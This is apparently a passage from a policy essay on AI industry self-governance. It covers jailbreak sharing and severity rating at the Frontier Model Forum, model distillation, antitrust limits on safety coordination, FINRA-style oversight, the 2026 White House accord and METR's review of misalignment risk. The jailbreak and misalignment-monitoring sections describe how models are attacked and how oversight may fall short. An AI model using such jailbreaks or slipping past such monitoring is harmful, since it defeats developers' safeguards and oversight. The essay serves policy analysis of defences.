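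When companies publish their testing methods, outsiders can compare them. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used a published reporting standard to examine what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included or left out of their reports on three models. Nobody outside the forum can make this kind of comparison for the warnings that its members exchange.

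### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The forum has made more progress on a common way to describe flaws. In November 2026 it released the first version of a framework for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Ferreira (2026) compared the framework to CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

The rating in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* combines scores for how much ability an attacker gains from a jailbreak, how wide a range of tasks it opens up, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover.

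How the scores are combined matters a great deal. Suppose each ran from 0 to 3 and the rating were their sum. A trick that anyone could find and use, but that revealed only what a textbook already explains, might score 0 for ability, 1 for range, 3 for ease of use and 3 for ease of discovery, for a total of 7. A difficult technique that let an expert attack a power grid might score 3, 2, 1 and 1, also a total of 7. Most people would want the company to fix the second one sooner, and a rule that gave the most weight to the ability gained would rate it higher.

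A company would probably also score its own flaws more leniently than a rival or an outside researcher would. The forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. It is taking public comments until December 21, 2026.

Anthropic had a particular reason to want such a scale, because the government had shut down its Fable 5 model for 18 days. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* attributes the shutdown to an alleged jailbreak that worked only for a narrow set of cyber tasks. When the model returned in July, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale it had been developing with partners. A shared scale might have helped both sides judge whether the flaw justified a shutdown. It could also help a developer argue that a flaw is too minor for the government to act on, which is another reason for people outside the companies to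 do some of the scoring.

Outside researchers find many of these flaws. One of the AI Frontiers article's authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in two of four frontier models. The article argues that researchers need better ways to report what they find. The forum's agreement currently covers only what members choose to tell each other. The forum could help by also accepting outside researchers' reports and passing them to every affected developer.

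### Sharing information about copied models

The best-documented use of the channel concerns a threat to the members' business as well as to public safety. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies were sharing information through the forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models.

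The copying relies on distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Developers often distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 brief, describes distillation as authorized when done within a company or under a permissive license. Adversarial distillation often breaks the developer's terms of use and relies on covert access.

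The safety argument is that a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier releases the model for anyone to download, nobody can monitor how people use it. Meserole also warned that state-linked hackers could use copied abilities against American infrastructure. He told Congress that foreign developers had once been 12 to 18 months behind the leading US models but were now about four to six months behind. He thought distillation had contributed.

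The commercial argument is simpler. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model doesn't want a competitor to copy it cheaply and undercut its prices. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) described a form of distillation by researchers as largely accepted if they weren't trying to build a commercial competitor. That condition protects the developer's sales, but it could rule out a harmless customer-service model while allowing a researcher to make a copy with dangerous abilities.

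Companies have a good reason to work together here, because a copier can spread its requests among them. Suppose each company investigates a group of accounts once the group has sent it a million suspicious requests. A copier that sends 600,000 to each of three companies would escape notice at all three, despite sending 1.8 million in total. The companies could catch it if they shared information about the accounts and their behavior.

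The cooperation seems to have been quite limited. Meserole said in June that, because of competition law, members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security reported that American companies were not working together to stop the copying. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account if the companies were sharing signs of copying but each was deciding alone how to respond.

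Because the companies profit from stopping the copying, their sharing information about it is weak evidence that they would share information that hurt them, though the profit doesn't make the danger any less real. A better test would be whether a company promptly tells its rivals about an embarrassing flaw in its own model. The forum says that members share vulnerabilities, but it has yet to describe one such warning, although it has published a brief and given testimony about copying. If it reported how many shared items concerned copying and how many concerned members' own flaws, outsiders could see which problem gets more of its attention.

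### What outsiders can and cannot find out

Here is how much of the forum's work is visible from outside:

| Subject | What an outsider can learn | What an outsider cannot learn from the forum's publications |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The six companies and the general entry criteria | Who applied and was refused |
| Budget | Total revenue and broad shares of spending | What each company pays |
| Publications | A dated list, with the full text of its guidance | What members removed from the drafts |
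| Votes | The names and job titles of the directors | The voting rules and how anyone voted |
| Items shared | The three categories and some general examples | How many items there were, who sent them and how quickly |
| Members' compliance | What each company publishes about its own policies and tests | Whether the forum thinks a member follows its guidance |
| Dissent | An occasional note that experts disagreed | Which company disagreed and why |

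The forum is most open about its finished work and least open about how its members behave. Many trade associations are the same, but most don't handle warnings about biological weapons, and few ask the public to rely on their members' restraint.

Dissent is especially hard for outsiders to see. The most informative examples are in the footnotes to the forum's biology proposal, where the forum admits that experts disagreed about how much to publish. Otherwise, outsiders have to look for small signs. When the forum released its jailbreak framework, it published supportive statements from people at Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Meta. The statement may be missing because Meta had doubts about the framework or because its press office missed a deadline.

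### What the forum could publish anyway

The case for secrecy is strongest for the technical details of an unfixed flaw, because publishing them would help attackers more than it would help the public. But the danger usually declines with time. In its biology proposal, the forum suggested that companies could share a vulnerability more widely once they had fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. By that standard, some of what members shared in 2025 might now be safe to describe. Members would still have to check that the same method didn't work on newer models.

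Protecting trade secrets justifies withholding training data, private tests and anything that shows how a company builds its models, but it is a poor reason to withhold the number of warnings that six companies exchanged in a year.

Legal risk is harder to dismiss. If a company warns others about a flaw that later harms someone, a lawyer could use the warning to show that the company knew about it. The forum argues that sharing soon loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Meserole also asked Congress to clarify when information that companies volunteer to the government might become public. Companies could well share more warnings if individual ones were protected from disclosure. Publishing totals that don't identify a company or a flaw carries much less legal risk.

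Companies already publish figures of this kind about other security problems. At the June hearing, Jack Cable, who runs the software security company Corridor, said that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 software vulnerabilities found with Mythos and that only 6% had been fixed. These figures showed Congress that repairs were falling far behind discoveries, while revealing almost nothing to attackers about where the remaining 1,410 flaws are.

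The forum could publish similar figures once a year:

- the number of items shared in each category, and how many of the six companies contributed at least one
- the number at each level of severity, using the new framework for cyber jailbreaks
- the typical time between discovering a flaw and warning the other members
- the share of flaws that the affected companies fixed within, say, 30 days

The number of items shared could be misleading on its own. If it fell from 40 to ten, the models might have become safer, or the companies might be sharing less of what they find. A company could also inflate the count by sending dozens of trivial warnings. To interpret the figures, someone has to know how many serious flaws the companies found but did not share.

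An outside auditor could estimate what proportion of serious flaws the companies share through the channel. Suppose the auditor picked 50 serious flaws at random from each company's internal records and found that 180 of the 300 had reached the channel. The estimate for the forum as a whole would be 60%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. For a single company with 30 out of 50, the margin would be about 14 points, which is still small enough to distinguish a company that shares most of its serious flaws from one that shares hardly any.

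The auditor would need access to sensitive records, and companies might keep worse records if they expected an audit. But four of the forum's six members accepted the principle of independent audits when they signed the September accord. The auditor could privately give each company its result and publish only the combined figures, without describing any flaws.

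## What competition law lets rival companies agree on

Rival companies take relatively little legal risk when they warn each other about dangerous flaws, but agreeing to release models more slowly is one of the legally riskiest things they can do together, even if they both want to prevent a disaster.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US competition statute of 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade a little, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has applied the section only to unreasonable restraints. Because the section covers only agreements, Anthropic can decide on its own to hold back a model for as long as it likes. But if it does so because OpenAI has promised to hold one back too, both companies may have to defend the arrangement in court.

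Companies can't avoid this by working through a forum. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the Supreme Court held that football teams could break section 1 through a company they owned jointly, because each team was still a separate business with its own interests. The same reasoning would apply to the six companies that vote on the FMF's board.

Losing such a case is expensive, because private plaintiffs can recover three times what they lost. Suppose 20 million people pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and a court finds that an illegal agreement made their subscriptions worth 5% less for six months. Each subscriber lost $1 a month, or $120 million in total, so the companies would owe $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect the full amount from any one of the companies.

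### How courts judge an agreement

Courts condemn outright agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. A judge won't listen to arguments that the prices were fair or the industry was in trouble, because such agreements almost always hurt buyers and examining each one would take years.

Courts judge most other agreements by weighing their effects, a method called the rule of reason. Suppose six developers agree to run the same cyberattack test before each release. A plaintiff would first have to show that the agreement harmed competition, for example by keeping a cheaper model off the market. The developers could answer that a common test lets customers compare models. The plaintiff could still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement, such as a promise to publish the results, would have achieved the same benefit.

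Safety is a weaker defense than one might expect. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 without deciding whether it was true. The Court reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, and that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

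Developers can still argue that a safety agreement makes competition work better, for instance by giving customers information they couldn't get themselves. They would find it much harder to argue that competition itself is the danger, which is the main argument for a slowdown. Most of the people a slowdown would protect are bystanders who don't buy AI models.

### Standards and the steel conduit case

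The Supreme Court's best-known case on private safety standards is *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes a model electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 it considered approving plastic conduit, tubing that protects electric wires in buildings. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it at the annual meeting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

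The association's board found that the steel makers had circumvented its rules without breaking them. But a jury found that Allied Tube, the largest of them, had restrained trade unreasonably, and awarded a maker of plastic conduit $3.8 million before tripling. Allied Tube argued that it had only tried to influence legislation, which competitors may lawfully do together. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the people voting were private parties, some of whom had money at stake.

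The Court accepted that safety standards can be good for competition, but wanted them to rest on objective expert judgment, under procedures that stop members with an economic interest from biasing the result. Independent directors therefore protect a forum legally as well as politically. If the developers of closed models alone voted for a standard that open-weight models couldn't meet, they would look much like the steel makers.

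### What a forum can do, from safest to riskiest

1. Publishing good practice is the safest, because every company remains free to ignore the advice. The risk rises if members promise each other to follow it and punish those who don't.
2. Sharing a flaw is nearly as safe. It helps each company improve its own product, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to cause problems. But a warning about an unreleased model can also reveal when a company plans to release it, which is one reason for the limits in the FMF's sharing agreement.
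3. Adopting a common test carries more risk because it can favor one kind of product. It saves members from duplicating work, however, and a court would probably weigh these effects rather than condemn the test outright. Members are safer if they only promise to run the test and publish the score than if they set a pass mark.
4. Refusing to certify a rival is riskier again, since it harms a particular company that has every reason to sue. The danger is greatest if customers won't buy an uncertified model. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court let a maker of gas burners sue over a missing seal of approval, because gas companies allegedly refused to supply gas for burners without one. Published criteria, written reasons and an appeal to people with no stake in the outcome all help the forum's defense.
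5. Agreeing to delay releases or slow development comes last, because the agreement reduces competition directly. Customers get a better model later than they otherwise would, and no company has to fear losing them to a faster rival.

The wording of an agreement can change its place on this list. Companies that agree "No member will release a model until it passes this test" can still compete to pass it quickly. Agreeing instead that "No member will release a model before March" removes that competition, so a developer whose model is ready in January gains nothing from its better safety work.

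A court might hesitate to condemn even the March agreement outright, because the Supreme Court reserves that treatment for kinds of agreement that judges know well. The developers could then give their reasons, but they would still have to deal with the engineers' case and explain their profits. In the earlier example, both companies earned more when neither rushed, so a plaintiff could say that they had agreed not to compete and had made money from it.

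### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. As Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini brought the case in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* places the plaintiffs in Florida and California.

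The plaintiffs allege that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely in public and on a single day. Amodei published his essay on September 12, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favorably within hours. They also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less.

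The plaintiffs object to private agreements that replace "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking for regulation or even an exemption from competition law. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that AI could kill everyone if self-serving agreements among powerful companies control how safe it is.

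The companies had not commented when Huamani asked them the day after the filing. As far as press coverage shows, the court had not ruled on the claims by early December 2026.

On the facts reported so far, the plaintiffs' hardest task will be proving an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has to contain facts that suggest an agreement, and similar behavior by competitors isn't enough. Three executives praised a proposal, but praising it didn't commit them to a date or a limit. The July statement was a request for governments to support a global slowdown, which competitors may legally make together. The plaintiffs would also need to show that the companies slowed down and that subscribers lost something as a result.

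Public statements can still form part of an illegal agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), film distributors received the same letter proposing restrictions on cinemas, knew that the others had received it, and then acted alike. The Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to infer an agreement. If the four AI companies later adopted matching limits on development, their statements of September 12 would become much stronger evidence of an agreement.

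### The request for a waiver

The second step of Amodei's plan was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He suggested that the government mediate talks between the companies, or at least allow them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

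Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin. He and Amodei may have disagreed less than it seems. Companies can start on common tests and outside checks today, as Altman said, but an agreed limit on the pace of development is much more likely to need the protection Amodei wanted.

Officials and legislators from the governing party reacted badly. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, whose agency enforces competition law with the Justice Department, said on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would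 give such powerful companies an exemption.

By early October the companies had apparently expanded their request. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says they asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than a waiver for conversations. The administration's term "moat-digging" refers to companies making it harder for others to compete with them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

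The idea had some support in Congress before Amodei's essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that earlier in the year senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of competition lawyers and economists about agreements between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The question was whether the law should treat these agreements as ordinary safety cooperation or whether they need special protection. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help.

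Of the seven anonymous answers that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce quotes, only one seemed open to an exemption. One expert opposed an exemption and wanted regulation instead, arguing that major developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives. Another pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". A third worried that even weighing safety against competition would take the agencies beyond their expertise, might conflict with the engineers' case, and would invite other industries to argue for their own good causes. Seven answers can't show how common each view is among experts, but the panel's reluctance to exempt businesses is notable because a business group convened it.

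### Ways to make cooperation lawful

Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argued that companies have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, wrote that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. These are the main options, old and new:

| Route | Who has to act | Protection from private lawsuits | Could it cover a slowdown? |
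|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance or a business review letter | Justice Department or FTC | None | Probably not |
| Statutory exemption | Congress | As much as the statute gives | Yes, if Congress says so |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The president and the attorney general | A defense that the companies have to prove | Perhaps, if officials tie it to national defense |
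| Government supervision of the forum | Usually Congress | Often strong, if officials really review decisions | Yes, if the supervisor approves it |

Guidance is the easiest to get. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, told the agencies in May that some US technology companies wanted guidance on collaborations involving AI. The agencies were already revising their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Several experts told the Chamber they wanted safe harbors back, meaning clear conditions under which the agencies won't normally object. But the main safe harbor of 2000 covered companies with at most 20% of a market between them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly exceed that, so the agencies would have to write a new one for safety work.

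In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described to it. In 2000 the department cleared the electricity industry's plan to exchange cybersecurity information. Such a letter doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs, so it would not have stopped the chatbot subscribers from suing. The department can also change its mind, as it did in 2020 about a letter it had sent in 2015 to the IEEE, an engineering standards body. Still, the department publishes both the request and its reply, so the public would learn what the companies wanted to agree on.

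A statutory exemption can protect companies from private lawsuits too, but Congress has to foresee how they might use it. In 1994 Congress let universities agree on how to calculate financial aid if they admitted students without considering their ability to pay. In 2022, the year the exemption expired, students sued a group of universities, alleging that they had broken this condition. By early 2024 ten of the universities had agreed to pay $284 million without admitting wrongdoing. A similar law for AI could expire after two years, cover only named activities such as joint tests, and require the companies to keep minutes for the FTC.

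Thomas suggested a way to form an early version of his self-regulatory body without new legislation. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to sponsor an agreement among AI developers to create it. The body would write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval, and the government could then choose to buy AI only from companies that followed them.

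The act has safeguards that a private forum lacks. The president must find that national defense may face a direct threat, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. Officials attend the meetings and someone keeps a transcript. An agreement lapses after five years unless the government renews it. In 2020 the government used these powers to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. That agreement was meant to get more goods to people who needed them, so applying the act to an agreement to release fewer AI models, or to release them later, would extend its use considerably.

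When the government supervises an agreement between competitors, officials take responsibility for its restrictions. The Supreme Court held in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) that investors couldn't bring a competition suit over conduct that the SEC actively regulated. But in 2015 it held that North Carolina's dental board, which practicing dentists controlled, had no immunity unless the state actively supervised it, even though it was a state agency. SAFA, as planned, couldn't rely on either protection, whereas a supervised self-regulatory organization created by statute probably could. Thomas would write an exception for safety coordination into the statute to make sure it was protected.

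None of these American routes protects a company in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition, unless they bring benefits that consumers share, go no further than necessary and leave real competition in place. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Its guidelines generally allow standards if anyone affected can take part in setting them, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply and outsiders can use the standard on fair terms. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the others. The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their technical cooperation were acceptable, including a standard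 filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

### Blocked cooperation and hidden cartels

There is some evidence that competition law already prevents useful cooperation. The FMF's sharing agreement took about a year of legal work, and members have been wary even of discussing how to detect copied models. Lawyers often advise clients to avoid anything close to the legal limit, particularly when one mistake could mean triple damages. But companies can also use competition law as an excuse for not sharing information they would rather keep from rivals, such as an embarrassing flaw.

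In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research program on exhaust pollution to delay pollution controls. It said they had agreed not to compete in developing or installing the equipment. The companies settled without admitting this. Cooperation on a public danger may therefore have left the public less protected, because each company no longer had to fear that a rival would solve the problem first. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article that favors industry self-regulation, treats competition law as the main constraint on it and recommends transparent procedures, due process and carefully limited information sharing.

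When companies share information about flaws or design tests together, the risk of a cartel is fairly low and uncertainty about the law is the bigger problem, so clear guidance would probably be enough. An agreed slowdown could prevent far more harm if Amodei is right about the danger, but it is also the activity most like a cartel, so the companies should not be able to authorize it themselves. If the government thinks a slowdown is necessary, it can order one directly, and the companies are free to ask for one together.

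SAFA's planners could find out how much competition law restricts them by sending the Justice Department a written plan for common tests and asking for a business review letter. A refusal, or a year without an answer, would give Congress a better reason to act than the companies' account of their lawyers' fears.

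## Who oversees the forum and what happens when a member breaks the rules

The Justice Department can tell rival developers whether it objects to a plan for common safety tests, but it won't check afterwards that they run the tests. At the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), nobody outside the member companies checks either.

### What the FMF can do to a member

The forum's guidance is only advice, so a member that ignores it breaks no rule. The conditions of membership are firmer and require a company to show, for instance, that its safety reviews can delay a release. But the forum has published nothing about inspections to confirm that this is still true a year later. It has also published nothing about fines, a way for the public or a member's employees to complain, or an outside body that reviews the board's decisions.

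The board could presumably expel a company, but that would be an awkward penalty because the company would stop getting warnings about dangerous flaws while its customers kept using its models.

The 2025 agreement on sharing information may have more force, because it is probably a contract. If a company used a rival's warning to improve its own product, the rival might be able to sue. A hospital that suffered an attack because one developer never warned another would have a much weaker case, since it isn't a party to the agreement.

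Government agencies have some power over the forum itself. The Internal Revenue Service could take away its tax exemption, and the competition authorities could sue if it became a cartel. Neither would assess whether the members' models are safe.

### How FINRA makes and enforces a rule

A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) can do much more to its members, because it has a government agency behind it. FINRA's system, under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), works like this:

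1. A broker that deals with the public has to join, with few exceptions. If it resigns, it has to give up that business.
2. FINRA's staff draft a rule, often after asking firms and the public for comments, and the board votes on it.
3. FINRA files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it and usually allows 21 days for comments.
4. The SEC approves or rejects the rule. It has 45 days from publication in a simple case and up to 240 in a contested one. A few kinds of rule, such as those on fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.
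5. FINRA's examiners inspect firms, visiting the riskier ones more often. They can demand documents and testimony, and FINRA can bar anyone who refuses from the industry.
6. A firm that has broken a rule usually settles. If it doesn't, a panel hears the case and can fine, suspend or expel the firm, which can appeal to a second panel inside FINRA.
7. The firm can then appeal to the SEC, which can reduce or cancel the penalty but cannot increase it.
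8. After that, the firm can go to a federal court of appeals.

The later steps work in large part because membership is compulsory. In 2011 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that FINRA couldn't sue a former member to collect a fine. Firms pay because FINRA can suspend them if they don't, and a suspended broker can't do business with the public.

The SEC also supervises FINRA itself. It can rewrite FINRA's rules and punish it for failing to enforce them, as it punished FINRA's predecessor in 1996.

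Congress has used the same model for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing, as Thomas notes in his design for an AI version. He expects an SRO for AI, left to itself, to write one set of rules to satisfy the law and then stop. Existing supervisors differ in what they can do about this. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the grid's SRO to propose a standard on a given subject, but it can't impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate. The SEC can write the rule itself. Thomas would let an AI supervisor set a deadline for a proposal and impose its own rule if the response fell short. Companies would rather draft the rule themselves than leave it to officials, so they would have a reason to write a decent one on time.

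Thomas also proposes that enforcement staff audit developers at every stage, from the choice of training data to the monitoring of released models. Models used only within a company would have to pass the safety tests too. The model in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident was still under evaluation, so a rule covering only released models would not have applied to it.

The SRO would impose the lighter penalties, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, and the supervisor would concentrate on imposing large fines and suspending models. Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who might need a license from the SRO to sign off on tests. An officer who signed off on a test that never took place could presumably lose the license and be unable to do the same job elsewhere.

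### From a federal regulator to SAFA

Thomas first proposed a supervised SRO for AI in April 2026. In June, Google adopted the idea in its framework for federal policy and called the body a "FARO". According to Thomas, Google wanted the rules to cover foreign models. In the long run, it wanted each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose July essay also called for federal supervision, told Axios he wanted his standards body operating before the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator of frontier AI, modeled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan.

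The SEC knows more about supervising SROs than any other agency does, but Thomas notes that it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He would build the supervisor around CAISI, which already tests frontier models, and separate CAISI from the standards institute that houses it.

CAISI has also had political trouble. In May, Axios reported that Chris Fall had recently become its director, replacing Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who was reportedly pushed out after four days. Thomas accepts that politics will affect any supervisor, so he relies on the SRO's board for independence.

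The Treasury-backed plan stalled when the administration couldn't agree on an executive order. 李 adds that Congress was moving slowly before the November elections and that the White House was not pressing for new AI rules. A signed order could have told agencies what to do, but the president would generally still have needed a law from Congress to make private companies join a body and obey its rules.

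The three companies then continued without the government. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a CNN report that Hassabis's essay had prompted their talks, which were under way before the alarm over AI safety in September. According to 李, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would have four main jobs:

- supporting tests of new models by third parties before release
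- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how laboratories should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- accrediting independent auditing organizations and individual auditors

The third job could be useful even if SAFA couldn't punish a company for breaking a promise. A promise to test a model "thoroughly" means little until someone decides which tests to run, for how long and on which version of the model. Once SAFA had written that down, an outsider could tell whether the company had kept its promise.

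The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI might lack the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to supplement its tests with others. The division of work between the two bodies and the rules on membership were also unsettled. Stan reported that the planners had not set out any enforcement powers.

### What the September accord requires

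Five days after SAFA's name became public, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. President Trump added his own signature. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

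1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and whether models "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
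4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee this work and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

Public companies have long had a similar arrangement for their accounts, but executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison, and a separate body under the SEC inspects the auditors. The accord has no equivalent of these penalties or inspections.

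An auditor who checks only whether controls are operating as intended doesn't have to assess whether they are good enough. For example, a filter designed to block the 500 most common requests for help with nerve agents would pass the audit if it blocked all 500, even if a chemist could get around it in an afternoon. Each company also chooses its own auditor, so it could choose one who interprets the job narrowly.

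Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he compared it to a constitution. Courts enforce constitutions, but they couldn't fine a company simply for breaking this accord, and Duball reported that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. A company that breaks its word risks bad publicity and the president's anger.

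Angering the president can hurt a company's business. In June his administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public use, a step that the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, called unprecedented. But he had that power before anyone signed the accord, and he doesn't have to use it against a company that breaks its promises.

A company that breaks its promise could also face legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and shareholders can sue over false statements. If Anthropic, now a public company, told investors that an auditor had checked its controls when none had, it could face serious legal trouble even though the accord has no penalties. Trump may not have had such enforcement in mind. Duball noted that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI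 and the CIA as agencies that would tackle bad actors, but left out the FTC.

Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start", and its text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. But David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump who did not sign it, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks thought the job was done. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path toward self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

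In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among the members. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how the FINRA system is supervised. The group could pressure a company that broke the accord, but it would need some other law to fine it.

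Companies have kept signing pledges since then. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reported on December 4 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among those that signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development. The principles followed a meeting with King Charles in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them.

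### What an outside reviewer can find

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review that went well beyond checking whether controls worked as intended. Anthropic had reported that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't want it to have. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, based mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk.

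On this reading, Anthropic had reached the right answer for a reason that won't last. If models are safe mainly because they can't yet do enough damage, somebody has to repeat the assessment for each more capable model, so a two-year certificate would be of little use.

The review also showed why access to unpublished material matters. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report, and those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

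A reviewer who wanted to do this regularly would need more than a report. The most useful additions would probably be the company's monitoring records, its list of incidents, access to unreleased models with their safeguards removed, and conversations with staff who knew they wouldn't be punished for speaking frankly. The reviewer would also need the right to publish conclusions without the company's approval. To its credit, Anthropic allowed METR to publish criticism, but a company that lets a reviewer in voluntarily can refuse next time.

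SAFA's planned accreditation could keep out auditors who don't know how to test a model, but it would do less about competent auditors who are afraid of losing a client. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that it would help to assign auditors at random, pay them from a central pool and have other people repeat some of their measurements. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. When the researchers made these changes for some plants, the auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

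SAFA could copy most of this without a law. Developers could pay into a common fund, and SAFA could assign each one an accredited auditor and have a second team repeat a few tests. Random assignment would be difficult at first because few organizations can audit a frontier developer, and some of them depend on developers for access to models.

### One breach under three systems

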